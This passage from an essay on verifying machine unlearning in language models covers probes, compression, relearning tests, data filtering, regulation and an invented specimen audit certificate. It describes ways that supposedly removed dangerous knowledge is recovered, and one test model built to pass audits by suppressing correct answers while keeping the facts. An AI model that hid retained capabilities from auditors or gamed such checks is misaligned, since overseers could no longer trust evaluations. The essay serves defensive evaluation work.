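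The RMU model's 30 percent was also low partly because the model often failed to answer in the required format. Only 40 percent of its replies were in that format, and about 40 percent of those were correct. The testers scored the other 60 percent of replies as guesses, at 25 percent, which gives an average of 31 percent (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25). Four other methods resisted rephrasing but also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, so some of their apparent success may have come from general damage to the models.

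Researchers can also look for an answer inside the model before it writes anything. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. Jang and colleagues found that probes could not usefully predict answers from the RMU model's activations, but probes on the ELM model became accurate once the filler text was added.

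RMU had removed the knowledge according to both tests, but Deeb and Roger had already recovered most of the lost accuracy by training a published RMU-edited Zephyr-7B model a little further. They argue that a probe can find information in the activations but is too weak to detect everything in the weights. A model may compute nothing useful about a question and still need only a little more training to compute the answer.

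*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a more recent attempt to detect suppressed knowledge from activations, also compares unlearning methods on the model Qwen2.5-7B. After two of them, the model reproduced almost none of the target text on any of three subjects. The two models were also tested with an attack meant to detect whether a given text was in the training data. The attack scored between 0.10 and 0.70 after one method and at least 0.998 after the other, which was higher than on the original model. This attack is more relevant to privacy than to dangerous knowledge, because whether a model was trained on a document is little evidence of what it can do.

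### Compressing the weights

Developers often compress a finished model so it runs on cheaper hardware. One way is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang and colleagues found that quantization can accidentally undo unlearning.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. A four-bit version of the model rounds the group's weights to multiples of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 8, rounding turns both values into zero and the edit disappears. An eight-bit version rounds to multiples of about 1.6, so 3 and 8 stay different. Unlearning methods tend to keep changes this small because larger ones would harm the model's other abilities.

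The results fit this explanation. Models edited with methods designed to protect those other abilities kept, on average, 21 percent of the target knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after four-bit compression. Eight-bit compression made little difference. With one method, four-bit compression raised the score for continuing the Harry Potter novels word for word from 13.0 to 75.6. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 13.6 after the same compression.

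Compression is especially good evidence because it adds no information. Nobody gave the model the novels again, so the text must have been in the weights all along.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making larger changes to only the most relevant parts of the network. In one case, this cut the compressed model's score on questions about the novels from 33.7 to 4.8, but also cut its score on a test of truthfulness from 32.7 to 0.2. Other unlearning methods did less damage when modified in the same way, but some of them made the model forget much less.

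### Relearning tests

A relearning test gives the model a short course of further training and measures how much comes back. It is the closest of these tests to the question of how fast a country could rebuild its nuclear forces. A convenient way to express the result is:

share recovered = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

A share of zero means nothing returned, and 100 percent means the model is back to where it was before unlearning. The figure needs to be reported with the amount of retraining, since almost any model can learn almost anything given enough data and time.

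In one experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays for invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then made it "unlearn" them by editing only the second half. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the first half. Accuracy was 98 percent at the start, 35 percent after unlearning and 83 percent after retraining. Retraining thus recovered about 76 percent of the lost accuracy, or (83 − 35) ÷ (98 − 35).

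Deeb and Roger split the invented birthdays at random, retrained the model on some and tested it on the others. Knowing one invented birthday doesn't help anyone guess another, so the model could not have learned the tested ones from the retraining. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2 percent on the test.

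Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and knowledge from its original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They report that retraining restored at least 88 percent of the accuracy for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU.

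Deeb and Roger calculated that 88 percent by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it is not the share of lost accuracy that the model recovered. This ratio is well above zero even if nothing returns. In the birthday example, it starts at 35 ÷ 98, or about 36 percent. The finding is still strong, because the retrained models ended up close to their original accuracy.

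The important exception was a model that had learned the birthdays in a separate, late stage of training, where two of the three methods held the ratio below 35 percent. Recently added facts may be easier to erase than facts the model learned in its original training. TOFU, a popular benchmark, uses facts about invented authors, which researchers have to teach the model first. Good results on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method erases facts from a model's original training.

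Studies from 2026 show that relearning is still a problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured their accuracy on the biology and computer-security parts of WMDP. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a newer variant, Adaptive-RMU. Some of the other versions seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had badly damaged the model, and unlearning had hardly changed some others.

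*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability in one TOFU test, while the next best method, PDU, scored 0.828. Both got worse after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material, so a model can do very well on the standard tests and still fail a retraining test.

### Did the knowledge survive, or did the model learn it again?

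The retraining in BLADE used the facts that the model was supposed to have forgotten. Even a model that had never seen those facts would learn something from this retraining. A rise in accuracy therefore mixes old knowledge with new, and only a comparison with such a model can separate them.

The right comparison for an edited model is one retrained without the data and then given the same further training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison. It trained several edited models again on forgotten TOFU facts, and those edited with older methods recovered the facts quickly. The model edited with the paper's own method, DareU, recovered them more slowly, but the model that had never been trained on the facts learned them more slowly still. The gap between the last two suggests that DareU also leaves some trace of the facts in the model.

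In experiments on image classifiers, Ha and colleagues found that after a classifier had "forgotten" a class of images, its internal representations of those images often stayed close together. They could restore the class with a handful of example images, and sometimes only one. But a network that has never seen a cat may also group cats together, because it has learned about fur and ears from other animals. Comparing the unlearned classifier with such a network can therefore change the conclusion about how much knowledge unlearning left behind.

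In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class using artificial points generated from the model itself instead of real images. They ran the same procedure on a model retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods left the class easy to restore, but only some left it easier to restore than in the retrained model. For the others, the recovery is not evidence of retained knowledge, because the class was at least as easy to restore in a model that had never learned it.

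The test questions can mislead too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP. A model could therefore gain 20 points over guessing by learning to pick the longest answer, without learning any biology. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Without such precautions, increases of 27 or 30 points on WMDP are harder to interpret.

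The best evidence that current methods leave knowledge behind therefore comes from tests that use compression, irrelevant filler text, or retraining on independent facts with a control. Retraining on the forgotten material itself is weaker evidence of what remained, but it still shows how quickly someone who has the material could restore the model, whatever the reason for the speed.

### Same answers, different weights

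Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if unlearning appeared perfect from a model's answers. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" on English only. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly the same outputs in both languages. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. Finally, they gave all three the same training in Korean.

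| Model | Starting weights | Outputs before the lessons | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random, then trained on English only | The standard for the others | Slow |
| Original model, imitating the oracle | Already trained on English and Korean | Practically the same | Fast |
| New network, imitating the oracle | Random | Practically the same | Slow |

The result was similar when the subject was multiplication and division. No test of outputs on these subjects could have distinguished the models beforehand, even though one of them had kept much of the knowledge it needed. This is the clearest demonstration that even perfect behaviour does not establish that knowledge has been removed. The models were tiny by current standards, at about 100 million weights, but it is hard to see why a larger model would contain less hidden knowledge.

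The experiment also suggests distillation as a remedy. Distillation means training a new model to imitate another, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods first and then distilled the result into a fresh network. The new network learned the wanted abilities but not most of the unwanted ones, and in some cases it relearned the unwanted ones almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

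Starting from a fresh network is expensive, so they tried damaging the old one instead:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

N is random noise and β sets its strength. If α is 0, the old model is unchanged, and if α and β are both 1, nothing of it is left. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it.

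The results were less impressive on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, with WMDP as the target. The method slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little repair, since they used text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data. A large developer could use far more, but the study did not show that this would close the gap.

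Others have tried to improve the editing itself. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal representations, which retraining easily restores. Its method changes the weaker patterns instead. In tests on WMDP and on historical dates, models edited this way recovered less knowledge after retraining than models edited with earlier methods. This is progress on knowledge a model has held since its original training, which is harder to remove.

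### Never teaching it in the first place

The most durable results come from models that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out documents on biology related to biological weapons. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a trained classifier decided which of these to remove from the last stage of training. The strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage, and filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. The models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

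The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the missing biology. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

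Filtering may work even better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens of medical text rather than whole documents, and trained models over a hundredfold range of sizes. In the largest, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing. The result is encouraging because medicine, which stood in for a dangerous subject, is spread across far more ordinary text than a narrow weapons subject would be.

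Still, 10,000 steps is not very many. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who could do that could train for longer. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000. They did not measure how much material a determined group would need.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they answered well. Adding circuit breaking made it much harder to get answers this way, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

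Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but much less well for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn these tendencies without any particular document. Filtering also requires a developer who already has a finished model to pay to train another one, which is the cost that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

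## What can an unlearning certificate claim if it covers only an access route?

The American team leader who signed for a destroyed SS-20 had strong evidence about the missile and none about its three nuclear devices. An auditor who asks an unlearned AI model a list of questions, gets no useful answers and signs a certificate is in a similar position. The parts correspond as follows:

| Nuclear forces | AI model |
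|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | Access route, such as a direct question |
| Warhead | Underlying capability, which is whatever the weights still make possible |
| Fissile material | Data and general knowledge from which someone could rebuild the capability |

This is only an analogy, and the closest published comparisons concern other problems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which is about treaties on AI hardware, concludes that, with preparation, the secrecy and cost problems of checking chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It notes that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and argues that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harm in advance.

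### Which parts of the analogy hold?

In both cases, the check covers what is easy to observe, and the owner keeps the rest. The United States had a reason to keep it because it wanted its fissile material, and a developer has one because deeper unlearning tends to damage other abilities it wants the model to retain.

The comparison with fissile material works best for facts that a model can infer from other facts. Suppose a developer removes the fact that a woman was born in Lisbon. If the model retains the facts that she and her brother were born in the same hospital and that the hospital is in Lisbon, it can still infer her birthplace. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls such a chain a supporting path and counts it as broken once the model loses at least one of its facts. If three separate chains lead to the birthplace, the developer must break all three, and each break may remove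 a fact that someone wanted to keep. The paper therefore also tests 30 facts from the neighbourhood of each target to see how many the model retains.

A dangerous capability has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of the knowledge behind it is ordinary chemistry or biology. Removing all of that knowledge would leave a model of little use to students or doctors.

### Where does it break down?

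Any text might be an access route to a language model's knowledge, so nobody can list the routes as the INF Treaty's two governments could list their declared missiles, with map coordinates. Jang and colleagues used irrelevant Hindi text to bring back the ELM model's knowledge. They also tried English and Latin filler, translations, and rewriting the questions as conversations and poems, but none of these stood out. They leave the reason for the difference to future research. An auditor who had tried only the English and Latin filler might well have passed that model.

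Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a more systematic version of the problem. They taught small models invented facts and then applied various unlearning methods. Some of the models looked adequate when tested on the phrasings used in training, but on new paraphrases they gave the right words about 17 times the probability that a model without the facts would.

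Unlike a warhead, a model can also be copied, and anyone with access to its weights can do this without leaving a trace in the original file. Developers also build new models from existing ones. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for derived models that nobody can properly trace, and notes that companies often know only their immediate suppliers and customers. A regulator therefore cannot use a certificate for one edited file as evidence about the unedited copies or the models that others have built from them.

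Retraining can also restore access to a model's knowledge much faster than a country can restore its missile force. The United States would need about six months to reload its submarines. The few hundred training steps that typically defeated earlier safeguards would take about half an hour at the pace of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining. Nobody is likely to notice half an hour of computing, whereas satellites have some chance of detecting a country rebuilding its missile force.

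Someone other than the developer may also restore what was unlearned. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain them, including people who don't know the certificate exists. By contrast, only the US government could put a W85 warhead back into service, so the Soviet government knew whom to blame if it did.

But copying also helps the auditor. An inspector could not take a warhead apart without learning its design, and could do it only once. An auditor can make a hundred copies of a model and try to restore the missing knowledge in each, without the copies leaving the developer's computers. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has little excuse for limiting the auditor to asking the model questions.

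### When is a route-only certificate enough?

A certificate that covers only an access route can be enough when users have no other route. If a company keeps the weights private, lets customers send text only through a website, and monitors the traffic, customers can't retrain the model. If someone finds a phrasing that still draws out the knowledge, the company can block it and suspend the account. Closing the obvious routes is then worthwhile even if the knowledge remains, much as scrapping the Pershing II was worthwhile even though its warheads were reused in bombs.

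The certificate still has to give numbers. If an auditor sends 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that users send, and none retrieves the material, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 percent:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A model with a 0.3 percent success rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing the test. On a service that receives a million such prompts a day, 3,000 would succeed. That many successes might be acceptable for song lyrics but not for instructions on making a weapon. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their prompts carefully.

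The same certificate is misleading if the developer releases the weights or sells retraining as a service, because the people it is meant to reassure can then alter the model in ways the auditor never tested. It is also misleading if someone steals the weights.

Privacy regulators already use a test that depends on who holds the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes it in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The same dataset can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the time and foreseeable technology. Under the draft, the holder should consider criminals and rogue employees where relevant, and should be wary of assuming that nobody has a motive. A contract that forbids identification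 can only supplement technical measures.

These rules would suit unlearning certificates well. By the same reasoning, a licence that forbids retraining a published model would be weak protection. The EDPB also recommends periodic reassessment, because identification tends to get easier.

A model may also change. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) made three small language models forget that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and then two unrelated facts. In the smallest model, the first edit cut the probability of the right answer from about 95 percent to 1 in 7,400. After the other two edits, it rose to about 1 in 130, which is only a partial recovery. The effect also occurred in a second model but was slight in the third. Schessl concludes that auditors should repeat their tests after every edit. Three tiny models and six facts are weak evidence, but repeating a test takes little effort.

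### Do regulators separate the route from the capability?

EU data protection law comes closest, though it concerns personal data and not capabilities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase data about them. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) treats a model as anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data directly from it and of obtaining the data by querying it are both insignificant. A developer therefore can't rely on queries alone to show that a model is anonymous. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase some or all of the data, or the model itself, according to Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance*.

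The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, distinguishes more clearly between blocking data and removing it. The EDPB concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. If sensitive data that a developer collected unintentionally, such as health information, appear in a model's output, the developer should block them immediately, for example with a stronger output filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. Unlearning could replace the filter if it can "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", but current methods cannot give that guarantee for large language models.

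The legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026) welcomes the EDPB's candour about what models can't unlearn but objects that the requirements don't always account for these limits. The objection seems less fair on this point, since allowing a filter in the meantime does account for them.

In practice, people who request erasure may get only a filter. Graßhoff and colleagues report that France's data protection authority allows a developer, in principle, to refuse an erasure request because retraining costs too much. Other lawyers argue that the GDPR entitles people to full retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues also note that a filter leaves the data in the model, and that developers have no standard way to verify approximate unlearning.

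The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce serious risks, but it sets no standard for showing that a developer has removed a dangerous capability. Its accuracy requirement for high-risk systems may even discourage unlearning, which often makes models less accurate.

American regulators have taken the blunter approach of ordering companies to delete whole models. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data it had collected unlawfully (Higgins, 2021, *FTC Orders AI Company to Delete its Model*). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes similar settlements with Amazon's Ring, over videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and with an education technology company.

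Deleting the whole model removes the knowledge along with every route to it, because no weights remain. It is like destroying the missile with the warhead still inside. But it works only if the company has every copy, and it also destroys everything useful in the model. The FTC may now order model deletion less often. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

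The erasure rules and the FTC's orders depend on where the data came from, so a model that learned from lawfully collected public text how to help with a weapon would violate neither.

### How could an auditor check more than the route?

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) proposes a test of the unlearning method in which an auditor secretly picks a random half of a set of data batches. The developer's software trains a model with those batches and then unlearns them. The auditor examines the result and guesses which batches were in the training data. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be right about half the time. A better score gives a lower bound on ε, the number that sets the strength of the mathematical guarantee.

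Methods with mathematical proofs produced very small bounds on ε, consistent with their guarantees. Common methods without proofs often produced bounds above 50. When ε is 50, the two probabilities in the guarantee can differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is no protection.

The auditor has to train many models and run unlearning on each, so the approach is impractical for a large language model. A low bound shows only that this audit found no leak. The result also applies to the method, so a developer who used a good method carelessly could still have a bad model.

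Yang and Yeung examined whether an auditor could certify particular models without a retrained one for comparison. They first ran their criteria on models that had never learned the facts, which is the result perfect unlearning would produce. With fixed pass marks, only one of these 45 models earned a certificate. After they adjusted the pass marks to match retrained models, the procedure could choose an acceptable unlearned model in 15 of 45 cases. In the other 30 it returned "uncertified", which they regard as an essential option.

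They also showed that a test can be too small to fail anyone. Their method compares a model's performance on m forgotten facts with its performance on n facts it never learned. Even the most incriminating ranking can occur by chance, and to reject any of K models at significance level α, the auditor needs:

C(m + n, m) ≥ K ÷ α

C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four facts of each kind, it is 70. The auditor needs at least 400 to test 20 models at a 5 percent level, so with only 70, every model would pass, however much it remembered. Raising n to 16 gives 4,845, which is more than enough. Adding facts for comparison takes almost no extra work, because the auditor only has to ask about them.

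A developer can still cheat. Yang and Yeung built a model that retained the facts but lowered the scores of the correct answers just before output. In 12 of 45 cases, it passed every test that ran the model without retraining it. They therefore limit their method to developers who aren't trying to cheat.

An auditor could instead look for hidden knowledge in the model's internal signals. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces such a measure, J-Access, and tests it on 398 versions of models edited with eight unlearning methods. J-Access predicted which models would recover their knowledge when attacked, but did little better than chance on individual facts. When the researchers trained models to score well on J-Access, their scores improved but the knowledge remained, and recovery may have become easier. An auditor should therefore keep some tests secret from the developer.

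Other schemes are meant to prove that the provider carried out the right operation. In *TrustErase* (2026), a user who receives an unlearned model sends it to a verification authority along with a secret "passport". The authority checks that the provider used the correct passport and that the model behaves as expected. But the authority also does the initial training and hands out the secrets, so everyone has to trust it. Its check resembles the INF inspectors' confirmation that workers had completed the steps in the protocol. Such a check is good evidence that the knowledge is gone only if the steps remove it.

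*SMS* (2025) requires any such check to detect the data in the original model and fail to detect them in the unlearned one. If the check does not detect the data in the original model, failing to detect them in the unlearned one is not evidence of unlearning, because the check may never have been able to find them.

Developers also need a reason to comply. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model the loss from unlearning as:

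loss = G × η² ÷ ε

Here η is the share of the training data that people want deleted, and G is a constant for the model. Halving ε makes unlearning stricter but doubles the loss, and doubling η quadruples it. A developer with many requests therefore has an incentive to unlearn less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues calculate that the regulator may then need fewer inspections, because weak unlearning is easier to detect. They also calculate that the regulator gets better value by announcing its inspection policy than by keeping it secret. Both results assume that the developer weighs fines against accuracy, and the formula comes from simpler models than today's chatbots.

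Finally, an auditor who tests only the requested items can miss damage elsewhere. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can make a model forget one subject by asking the developer to remove others that share its internal representations. The developer's check then passes because the requested items are gone.

### A specimen certificate

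The model in the certificate below, Corvin-8, is invented, as are its maker, Halden, and all the figures. Halden wanted the model to forget 1,800 restricted laboratory protocols. The right-hand column is an overstated version of the certificate, with a cross after each claim that the tests do not support.

| | Specimen certificate | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Corvin-8, version 3.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights file | All Corvin models ✗ |
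| What Halden removed | Halden edited the weights to stop the model answering questions about the 1,800 listed protocols. It did not retrain the model without them. | Halden permanently deleted ✗ all hazardous biology ✗ |
| Routes tested | 1,000 four-option questions: 27% correct when asked directly, at most 31% in 12 rewordings, and 34% after four-bit compression. The unedited model scored 66%. Guessing gets 25%. | No prompt can retrieve the knowledge ✗ |
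| What Halden kept | General biology and chemistry in the model, the protocols, and an offline copy of the unedited weights | Nothing hazardous remains ✗ |
| Recovery effort tested | Retraining on 500 related examples without the answers took four processor-hours, cost about $12 and raised the score to 58%. The same retraining raised a model that had never seen the protocols from 26% to 33%. | The model resists tampering ✗ |
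| Side effects | On 5,000 questions about other subjects, the largest fall was three points, in virology | The model lost no other abilities ✗ |
| Who holds the weights | Only Halden. Customers send text through a monitored interface and cannot retrain the model. | Safe to release or retrain ✗ |
| What voids it | Any change to the weights, any release or theft of them, a retraining service, a connection to a search tool, or the passing of six months | Valid indefinitely ✗ |
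| Finding | The tested questions no longer retrieve the protocols reliably through Halden's interface. Removal of the capability: uncertified. | Certified as unlearned ✗ |

The recovery test rules out the word "deleted". Retraining restored 79 percent of the lost accuracy, or (58 − 27) ÷ (66 − 27). The model that had never seen the protocols gained only seven points from the same examples, so most of the 31-point rise probably came from knowledge that was still in the weights. If Halden had refused this test, the certificate should have said "not tested", and the finding would have been the same.

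The fingerprint serves the same purpose as the identifiers given to mobile missiles under START I. It ties the results to one file, and anyone can check whether Halden is still using that file. It can't show how many other copies exist, so an auditor should say that the statement about who holds the weights depends on Halden's word and its security records.

"Certified as unlearned" is the most tempting overstated claim because it is short and sounds technical. A researcher might think Halden has proved a value for ε, and a customer might think the knowledge is gone. A regulator could reasonably accept the specimen for Halden's monitored interface, if a few correct answers would do little harm, but reject it for a release of the weights. Once the weights were released, anyone with 500 suitable examples and $12 could restore most of what Halden had tried to remove.
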